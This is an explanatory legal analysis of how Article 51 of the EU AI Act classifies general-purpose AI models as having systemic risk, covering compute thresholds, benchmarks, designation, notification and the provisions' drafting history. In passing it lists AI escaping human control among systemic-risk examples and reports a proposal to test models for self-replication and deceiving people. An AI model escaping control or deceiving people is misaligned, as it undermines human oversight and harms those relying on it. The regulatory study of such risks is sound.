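# High-impact capabilities under Article 51 of the EU AI Act: classifying AI models by evaluation

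## What is a model with systemic risk, and what follows from being one?

The AI Act is a European Union regulation that sets common rules for artificial intelligence in all member states. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and puts extra duties on companies that offer the most capable ones. These are legally called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Classification depends mainly on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 sets out how to establish this.

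According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the law is meant to keep the single market working while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Some member states had already begun to explore national AI rules, and lawmakers feared that diverging rules would split the market. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Smuha contrasts the EU's choice of binding law with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most of what regulators around the world have produced.

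### Why a law about uses has a chapter about models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, sorted AI by use when it proposed the Act in 2021, and the final law keeps that scheme. According to the Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act bans social scoring, treats software that marks exams or sorts job applications as "high-risk", and leaves most other systems with few obligations or none.

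Sorting AI by use works when it has a specific use, but a general-purpose model may have thousands. Different companies can build the same model into a recruitment tool, a homework tutor and a programming assistant. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament therefore changed the proposal. The timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that they added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and the Act now regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

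The European Commission explained the need for such a chapter in its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A company that builds a product on another developer's model must understand that model to meet its own obligations, so the developer must supply the information. The most advanced models may also pose dangers of their own, so the rules apply however anyone later uses the models.

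The AI Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" based on their use, and models as having "systemic risk" based mostly on their capabilities. A company that puts its own model into its own recruitment software may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

### The main terms

The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists most of the definitions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

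That definition sets no numerical threshold for how general a model must be. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, summarised in its *General FAQ*, offer a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model trained with more compute than this may still be too narrow to qualify, and one trained with less may be general enough.

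A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for very large, very small and fractional values. Developers measure the computation used to train a model by the total number of these operations. 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros, and the corresponding threshold for systemic risk, 10^25, is a hundred times higher. Drawing on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, the Commission put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros.

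A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The word appears in Article 51, but none of the 68 definitions in the original Article 3 explains it.

The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge and wherever it has its headquarters. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts an existing model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

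Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) includes among its examples incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, the manipulation of people and threats to their fundamental rights.

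The definition of systemic risk includes capability, so a harm that any modest model could cause, however common, is hard to fit within it on a literal reading. The Commission does not have to prove that a particular model is dangerous before the extra duties apply. High-impact capabilities are enough, unless the provider successfully contests the classification. The provider's duties then include looking for the dangers.

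### What every provider owes, and what systemic risk adds

The basic duties appear on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
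- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. These duties mostly involve documenting information and sharing it, and a provider can fulfil all of them without changing how the model behaves.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during the model's development. It must track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. Under the Act, serious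 incidents include those that lead to a death or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, because someone who steals a copy can use it outside the provider's controls.

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the 10^25 threshold. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the hardware in advance, so the two weeks can start before training ends.

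The classification matters most to developers who release their models openly. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its parameters and architecture public, is normally exempt from much of the paperwork, but loses that exemption if the model has systemic risk. The Commission has pointed out that some protective measures are harder to apply after an open release, so the provider may have to assess and reduce the risks beforehand.

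| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
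| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity of model and infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Under Article 51, an evaluation measures how capable a model is, to decide whether it belongs in the class of models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires an evaluation for a different purpose: the provider of a model already in that class must test it for dangers. The same test results may be useful for both, but good safety results would not by themselves take a model out of the class, because a model can be both highly capable and well protected.

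Most of the relevant providers show compliance with these duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up with the AI Office. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give providers more certainty because the law presumes that a provider following them complies. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, so there is still no official European standard for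 the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 mentions.

### Dates

The rules on general-purpose models came into effect in stages:

- 2021: the Commission published its proposal.
- December 2023: Parliament and Council reached a political deal in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which those two institutions and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law.
- 1 August 2024: the Act entered into force, after formal adoption that spring.
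- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained its powers to enforce them.
- 2 August 2027: models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, because the necessary technical standards were late. Those rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment did not change the date when enforcement against providers of general-purpose models starts.

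### Who enforces the duties, and with what

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office are references to the Commission. National authorities share the work on many AI systems, but only the Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that worries them.

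The Commission can also adjust some of the rules it enforces, including the documentation requirements and the thresholds in Article 51. It does so by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law under powers that the law grants.

Christoph describes the enforcement powers as a series of escalating steps. The Office can first demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the scientific panel has raised an alert, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do this. If it finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

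In practice the Office prefers to start with dialogue. In its answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve. Limited staffing may be part of the reason. Christoph judged the unit that oversees models with systemic risk to be small for its task, and cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

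According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph put the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all these cases and does not include the lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million that Christoph mentions for withholding information or access. The provider has a right to a hearing before the decision, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

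### The ways into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists three ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is evaluation, in which appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks, show that the model has high-impact capabilities. The second is a legal presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The third is designation, in which the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

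## How does the Article 51 test work?

To find out whether its model has systemic risk, a provider has to read Article 51 together with the definition in Article 3(64), the procedure in Article 52 and the criteria in Annex XIII. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed none of these provisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows no insertions or deletions in them. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 has the same wording for Article 51.

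### The evaluation route

Article 51(1)(a) applies to a model if an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" shows that it has high-impact capabilities. Benchmarks and indicators are among the tools it mentions. Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The test therefore requires measuring a model's capabilities and comparing them with those of the most advanced models.

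The Act does not specify who measures a model's capabilities, which tools are appropriate or how close two results must be to "match". Benchmarks are one permitted tool, but a regulator could also use others, such as testing by experts.

A model enters the class under this provision without any formal decision. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model belongs to the class as soon as it meets the condition, and its provider must comply with the extra duties from then on. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

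### The compute presumption

Under Article 51(2), a provider can check the condition in Article 51(1)(a) without measuring capabilities, by adding up the operations used in training and comparing the total with 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total covers pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data.

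The European Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Compute used for training after release therefore also counts, so a model that launches below the threshold can cross it later.

A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and is in the class unless its provider successfully contests this, but Article 51 does not presume that a model below the threshold lacks those capabilities.

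### Designation and the seven criteria

To designate a model under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission must find that it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). Annex XIII, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts during training;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes;
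- (c) the computation used for training, in FLOP or estimated from cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text or images, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type, and special inputs such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
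- (f) its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Benchmarks appear twice in the classification rules, in Article 51(1)(a) and in criterion (e) of Annex XIII. They are one of seven criteria in the annex, which sets no fixed weight or pass mark for them. Having 10,000 business users creates a presumption about a model's reach, but the Commission must still make an "overall assessment" under recital 111.

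Criteria (f) and (g) have little to do with a model's capabilities. The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers that a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the internal market for other reasons. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a widely used but mediocre model, the provider could argue that the definition rules this out. The Commission could answer that this reading would make the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) redundant.

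### The power to change the test

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, when necessary, that amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and supplement the benchmarks and indicators. These acts are meant to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also amend the criteria in Annex XIII under Article 52(4).

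The reference to thresholds in paragraph 1 is puzzling, because that paragraph contains no number. It presumably means the capability level in Article 51(1)(a). If so, the Commission could define that level as a score on named benchmarks. The Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines and expects delegated acts to specify the tools and methodologies further.

Article 51(3) does not settle what legal effect such a score would have. The score could create a second presumption, which a provider could contest, or it could serve as the measurement itself. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on the political deal of December 2023, favours a presumption, because it describes high-impact capabilities as presumed either from compute or from benchmarks still to be defined. The final Article 51(2), however, mentions only compute.

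The Commission has been slow to use these powers. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a press report on an internal Commission note. According to that report, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, but the systemic-risk criteria were among the items it had set aside.

### Notification

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two-week notification deadline depends on the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets this condition.

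The European Commission's guidelines set out a compute-based procedure for the notification duty. Before the large pre-training run starts, the provider estimates the total computation it will use. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If it does not, the provider must still monitor actual and expected use throughout the model's lifecycle. The notification should state the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

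Until the Commission adopts a delegated act with further benchmarks or thresholds, it recognises only two triggers for the notification period under the guidelines, and test scores are not among them. The triggers are the compute threshold and a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1) and may fine the provider. In that case, the extra duties apply from when the model met the condition, so the provider may already be in breach of them. If the Commission instead designates a model under Article 52(4), using Annex XIII, the duties start when it informs the provider.

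The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information.

### What a provider may argue

Under Article 52(2), a provider can contest the classification in its notification by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, although it meets the requirement, exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

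The requirement in this wording is the condition in Article 51(1)(a) that the model have high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, the provider would therefore have to concede that its model is as capable as the most advanced ones and show that it nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The European Commission also allows a provider to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities and that the presumption from compute is wrong in its case, because systemic risks are by definition specific to those capabilities.

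Low benchmark scores can therefore help. The guidelines ask providers to include what they know about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, with actual or forecast benchmark results. Providers often have only a forecast, because they may notify the Commission before training begins. They can base the forecast on a scaling analysis, which uses smaller training runs to predict the performance of a larger one. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, parameters, training data and techniques, types of input and output, expected use of tools, and context length (the amount of text the model can handle at once).

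Poor scores do not guarantee that a provider will rebut the presumption, however. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training has a better case than one whose model has the same scores and ten times the compute.

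Safety measures do not affect a model's classification. The Commission will reject a provider's argument that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk because its filters block dangerous requests. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing, and the filters are part of how the provider does so.

The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Before the Commission rejects them, the provider has a right to see a draft of the decision, to respond, and to consult its file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the underlying facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A forecast that proves too low could therefore require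 a new notification. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this procedure with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law under which large technology companies can contest their designation as "gatekeepers". Under the Digital Services Act, a large platform has to go to court to do so. The commentary suggests that lawmakers allowed a rebuttal because they knew little about the risks specific to highly capable models.

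A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation after reassessment, the provider must wait at least another six months before requesting another.

### Which models are the most advanced?

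The definition in Article 3(64) is relative, so applying it requires first deciding which models to compare with. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* interprets it as a rough attempt to capture "frontier" models, the kind that concern the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. This interpretation identifies the right companies but not how many of their models belong to the group.

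The test's strictness depends on how many models count as the most advanced. If only the best one counts, hardly any other model will match it. If the best twenty count, a model could qualify by equalling the weakest of them. The plural "models" in Article 3(64) suggests a group, but the Act sets neither its size nor a maximum distance from the leader. The European Commission's guidelines do not settle this either. They treat having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being among the most advanced models, which is circular because a model is among the most advanced if it matches the most advanced. To apply the test, the Commission would have to choose a reference model and use its score as the cut-off.

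It is also unclear whether models that a company keeps to itself can set the standard. Article 3(64) compares a model with other "general-purpose AI models", and Article 3(63) excludes from that term models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. On this reading, a laboratory's unreleased prototype cannot raise the standard for other models. But the exclusion may not cover every internal model. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. If a company's in-house model does, it could count among the most advanced, even though outsiders might have no results to compare with. Article 3(64) does not limit the comparison to models available in the EU.

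### Recorded by whom?

The Act creates no official register of test results, although the word "recorded" implies that evidence of the capabilities exists somewhere. The public list of models under Article 52(6) need not include their scores.

Providers must keep documentation of their model's evaluation results, unless the open-source exemption applies. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires more detail, including the evaluation criteria and metrics. The Commission can demand this documentation, but a competitor cannot demand it to check whether its own model matches the most advanced models.

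The 2023 commentary names several public leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena and the Open LLM Leaderboard. It also describes HELM, a project that tests language models on many tasks and measures qualities such as accuracy, robustness and bias. None of these has legal status under the Act, so a provider and the Commission could rely on different records and reach different conclusions about the same model. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the Commission refrained from giving an exhaustive list or methodology for determining systemic risk.

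### At what date, and does a model ever leave?

The European Commission expects the level of capability required by the definition to rise as capabilities increase and risks evolve. Article 51(3) supports this view, because it requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. The definition could also be read as a fixed level, set by the best models of 2024, when the Act entered into force. The Commission rejects this reading, which would give providers certainty but would soon cover almost every new model.

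When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which can be long before release. For example, a provider might notify before training begins and forecast scores equal to those of the best models then available. Competitors may be well ahead by the time the model is on the market, but under the guidelines the Commission still compares it with the models available at notification.

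It is less clear whether a model stays in the class as it ages. One view is that it leaves automatically once better models have overtaken it, because Article 51(1) applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and an old model no longer matches the most advanced ones. The duty to keep the public list up to date also suggests that models can come off it.

The opposing view is that a model stays classified as having systemic risk until the Commission decides otherwise. Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models the Commission has designated. Other providers present their arguments against classification when they notify the Commission, and Article 52 does not mention a later opportunity. Even a provider whose arguments succeed must comply until it hears of the decision. The compute presumption also supports this view. A model's training compute never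 falls, so a model above 10^25 FLOP remains subject to the presumption however far it is behind the most advanced models, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

One practical reason to keep such models in the class is that a model that can help someone attack a power grid does not lose that ability when a competitor releases a better one. Yet the definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the 2023 commentary raised the question of whether it would exclude known risks of smaller models even once those risks had become systemic. The procedural rules seem to favour continued classification, so a provider that stopped complying on its own judgement would take a considerable legal risk.

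### Every ability, or only some?

A model may equal the most advanced models at programming but fall far behind them in biology or languages. Article 3(64) does not specify whether such a model "matches" them.

On a strict reading, a model must match the most advanced models in every capability. The definition refers to "the capabilities" recorded in those models, without singling any out, and the chapter concerns models that are general by definition. Under recital 111, tools and benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. But if different companies lead in programming, biology and languages, there may be no model that matches the best result in every field. Applied literally, the strict reading would then exclude even the leading models from the class.

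On a broad reading, a model meets the test if it matches the most advanced models in some important ability. Article 3(64) requires "capabilities that match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, without specifying "all capabilities". Criterion (d) of Annex XIII supports this reading because it refers to thresholds for each type of input and output and mentions biological sequences. The purpose of the rules also supports it, since a model that equals the best at hacking could be dangerous even if it writes poor essays. But if any ability is enough, a small model could qualify by leading a single obscure benchmark.

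A middle option would combine results from several fields into one overall measure, perhaps with separate thresholds for especially dangerous abilities. The Act permits this but does not require it, and the guidelines do not specify which reading applies. Many borderline cases would depend on the choice of benchmarks and weights, so that choice is as important as the cut-off score.

### Does the evaluation route bind a provider below the threshold?

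The Commission has not named a method for measuring the capabilities of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The most important dispute is whether Article 51(1)(a) can impose duties on the providers of these models before it does.

There is a good textual argument that a model can trigger the notification duty without meeting the compute threshold. A model has systemic risk if it meets "any" of the conditions in Article 51(1), and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that one of them is met. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), without mentioning FLOP. The summary on the European Commission's page for Article 52 tells providers to notify when a model meets the compute threshold "or high-impact capabilities", although the page says its summaries are not legally binding. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now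 Applicable* also describes the duty broadly, as arising when a model meets the requirements for high-impact capabilities, but its practical advice concerns compute estimates.

The opposite view is that the evaluation route has no effect until the Commission specifies a method. Article 51(1)(a) requires capabilities "evaluated" with appropriate tools, and a provider can hardly know whether it has met a standard that nobody has defined. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* ties notification to the requirements "that lead to the presumption", which at present means compute. The European Commission follows this approach by limiting the notification triggers to the compute threshold and large modifications.

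The guidelines narrow the duty to notify but do not declare the evaluation route inactive. They state that a model is in the class as soon as it meets either condition in Article 51(1), and that the extra duties apply from then on. A provider could therefore owe the Commission no notification but already have to test its model for dangers, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

A court might well find that Article 51(1)(a) applies below the threshold, because recitals and guidelines cannot override the wording of an article. Punishing a provider for not notifying the Commission would be much harder, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, and a provider that followed its published guidance on notification would have a strong defence.

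The Commission can also designate a model itself. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 113 Subsequent classificaton of AI models with systemic risk* envisages this for models that meet the requirements but were previously unknown to the Commission, and for models whose providers failed to notify it. Under the guidelines, the Commission can designate a model for a missed notification only if the provider breached a duty to notify. For a model below the threshold, whose provider has no such duty, the Commission would therefore probably use Article 52(4) and Annex XIII.

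### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and offers it in the EU. The model matches the best available models on public tests. It generates text, and its training used fifty times the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the Commission's rule of thumb, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model and the basic duties apply.

The compute presumption does not apply, since the model's total training compute is only half the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider must keep counting, however. If further training will take the total past the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this.

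The company would have to notify if it had instead spent the 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying another developer's model that already had high-impact capabilities and had taken less than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the one-third rule for modifications, the company would then become a provider in its own right.

Under the evaluation route, there is a strong case that the model has high-impact capabilities if public tests are appropriate tools and cover the abilities that matter. If Article 51(1)(a) applies without a named method, the model is already in the class and the provider must comply with Article 55. Under the guidelines, the provider still does not have to notify, but a cautious provider might do so voluntarily or ask the AI Office for its view.

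Designation is a clearer way to bring the model into the class, but it depends on the Commission. The scientific panel could send a qualified alert, or the Commission could start the process on its own. The test results would favour designation under criterion (e), although the modest compute would count against it under criterion (c). If the model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the law would also presume that its reach was high. Under Article 52, the Commission "may" designate the model in these circumstances but is not obliged to.

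Finally, the Commission could adopt a delegated act that sets a cut-off score on named benchmarks. If the act made that score a trigger and the model reached it, the provider would have to notify the Commission.

| Route | Is the model in the class? | Who must act? | When do the extra duties begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation route, no method named | Disputed | The provider must comply if the route already applies, but need not notify under the guidelines | When the model meets the condition |
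| Compute presumption | No | The provider must keep counting | If the total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Only if the Commission decides so | The Commission, with or without an alert from the scientific panel | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Evaluation route with a benchmark cut-off | Yes, if it reaches the cut-off | The Commission must first adopt a delegated act; the provider then notifies | When the model meets the new requirement |

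## How did an evaluation test get into the Act?

Negotiators wrote the evaluation test into the Act in the last weeks of the trilogue, in November and December 2023. Parliament's position of June 2023 imposed duties on all "foundation models", the term then used for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. The Council's position of December 2022 dealt with general-purpose systems that companies might put to high-risk uses. Until autumn 2023, neither institution had distinguished models by capability, so neither had needed a way to measure it.

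### "Very capable" by what measure?

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. On 17 October it outlined a compromise in a note to their ambassadors (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). All foundation models would have basic transparency duties. "Very capable foundation models" would have additional duties, including testing by outside experts and a system for assessing and reducing risks. Further rules would cover general-purpose systems used "at scale", provisionally defined as those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end-users.

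The presidency defined very capable models as those that surpassed the existing state of the art, with abilities that experts might not yet fully understand. It acknowledged that the tools to predict and measure such capabilities did not yet exist, so it proposed using training compute instead, with a threshold set at the amount expected of the best models due in 2024 and 2025. The law would presume that a model above this threshold was very capable unless its provider showed otherwise. In exceptional cases, the AI Office could treat a model below the threshold as very capable, for instance after a warning from scientists.

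The presidency intended to supplement compute with other measures. It noted that the proxy came from very recent research that covered only large language models. The Commission would later adopt implementing acts, under the supervision of member states, setting out "the concrete tools and methodologies to predict and measure" capabilities, and would adjust the compute figure in line with them. The presidency also suggested the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model as additional metrics.

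The final Act follows much the same plan. It defines the class by capability, uses compute as a presumption and leaves the choice of measuring tools for later. But the October definition required a model to surpass the state of the art, while the final Act only requires a model to match it. Because its compute figure was also aimed at the next generation of models, the October version might have left out every model then on the market.

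Three days later, negotiators had still not settled how to measure capability. Euronews (2023) reported on 20 October that they were looking for technical criteria to decide which models the rules should cover, according to Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. He had no doubt that the rules would cover ChatGPT.

### Google's proposal

Google responded to the presidency's plan that month in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a non-paper (an informal document circulated for discussion). Google preferred that the law create no special class of models. Under this approach, the Act would regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, and a code of practice would cover the most advanced models. If lawmakers insisted on a special class, Google wanted them to define it by performance, which evaluators would assess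 by testing a model's outputs. It rejected compute, training data and user numbers as criteria.

On compute, Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the architecture, training algorithm and dataset stayed the same. Developers change all three constantly. Google pointed to LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that had performed surprisingly well, and to "distilled" models, which learn to imitate larger ones. It also described two hypothetical models that a compute threshold would treat alike because both were trained with the same number of FLOP. The developer of one checks its data for bias and errors and tests the model continuously for safety, while the developer of the other does neither.

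Google objected to user numbers as a criterion because they change over time and nobody knows them until a model is on the market. A few users in critical sectors could cause great damage with a model that millions of others use for trivial tasks. Users are also hard to count when a model reaches them through many other companies' products. Google considered the amount of training data equally uninformative, since a model trained on a small dataset can be risky and developers can fine-tune a large model towards riskier uses. It also thought that counting the high-risk applications built on a model would subject the provider to two sets of rules under two regulators.

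Google explained its alternative by comparing performance evaluations to crash tests for cars, which assess the finished product rather than how it was made. The comparison supports testing outputs over counting inputs, but it fits poorly with a test that decides who has extra duties. A good crash-test result counts in the manufacturer's favour, whereas a good result in a capability test like the one in Article 51 brings the model into the class and adds to its provider's duties.

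Google's paper did not separate tests for harmful outputs from tests of capability. It recommended benchmarks partly because they take account of a model's built-in safety features, as tests for harmful outputs do. It also wanted benchmarks to identify models that perform significantly better than others across a wide range of tasks. A highly capable model with good safeguards could do well on both kinds of test, but the first result would be a reason not to classify it as high-impact and the second a reason to do so. The Commission later settled this in its guidelines by disregarding safeguards when it classifies a model. Google conceded that capability is not the same as risk, since a less capable model can be more dangerous if someone uses it in a high-risk area or can remove its safety filters.

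Google also conceded that benchmarks and evaluations were "very nascent" and that the field had no commonly established ones. The presidency had said much the same, but the two disagreed about who should develop the measuring tools. Google argued that any tools the Commission set in implementing acts would already be out of date. It wanted voluntary codes to set the methods and thresholds, and thus to determine which models the rules would cover.

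This would have given the developers of the most advanced models, including Google, a say in whether the extra rules applied to them. But Google wanted an expert authority to organise the process and base it on consultation, scientific research and emerging international standards.

### Other proposals

European companies also objected to classifying models by compute, but some doubted that evaluation was ready to replace it. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the developers Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, dismissed the presidency's definition on 24 October. The signatories argued that a FLOP count needs constant updating, is easy to circumvent and shows only that a model is large. They called evaluating foundation models an unsolved question, mainly because developers disclose too little about their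 code, data and training.

They therefore proposed sorting models by openness. A provider that published its model, documentation on its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Other providers would face external testing before release and independent audits afterwards. A regulator could have applied this rule without measuring capability, but the rule would have exempted even the most capable model if its provider released it openly. The final Act instead withdraws the open-source exemption from models with systemic risk.

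Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), a policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks, was more favourable to using a compute threshold. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, proposed an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which seven models already exceeded. Bas argued that compute is easy to measure and correlates strongly with performance, but noted that performance on individual tasks is harder to predict and that models trained with more compute do worse on some tasks. Bas also noted that some narrow models, such as those for drug discovery, can be dangerous despite using little compute. Bas therefore wanted regulators to complement the threshold with other benchmarks. Independent experts would also evaluate models above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as replicating themselves or deceiving people. This evaluation resembles the duty now in Article 55 more than the classification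 test in Article 51.

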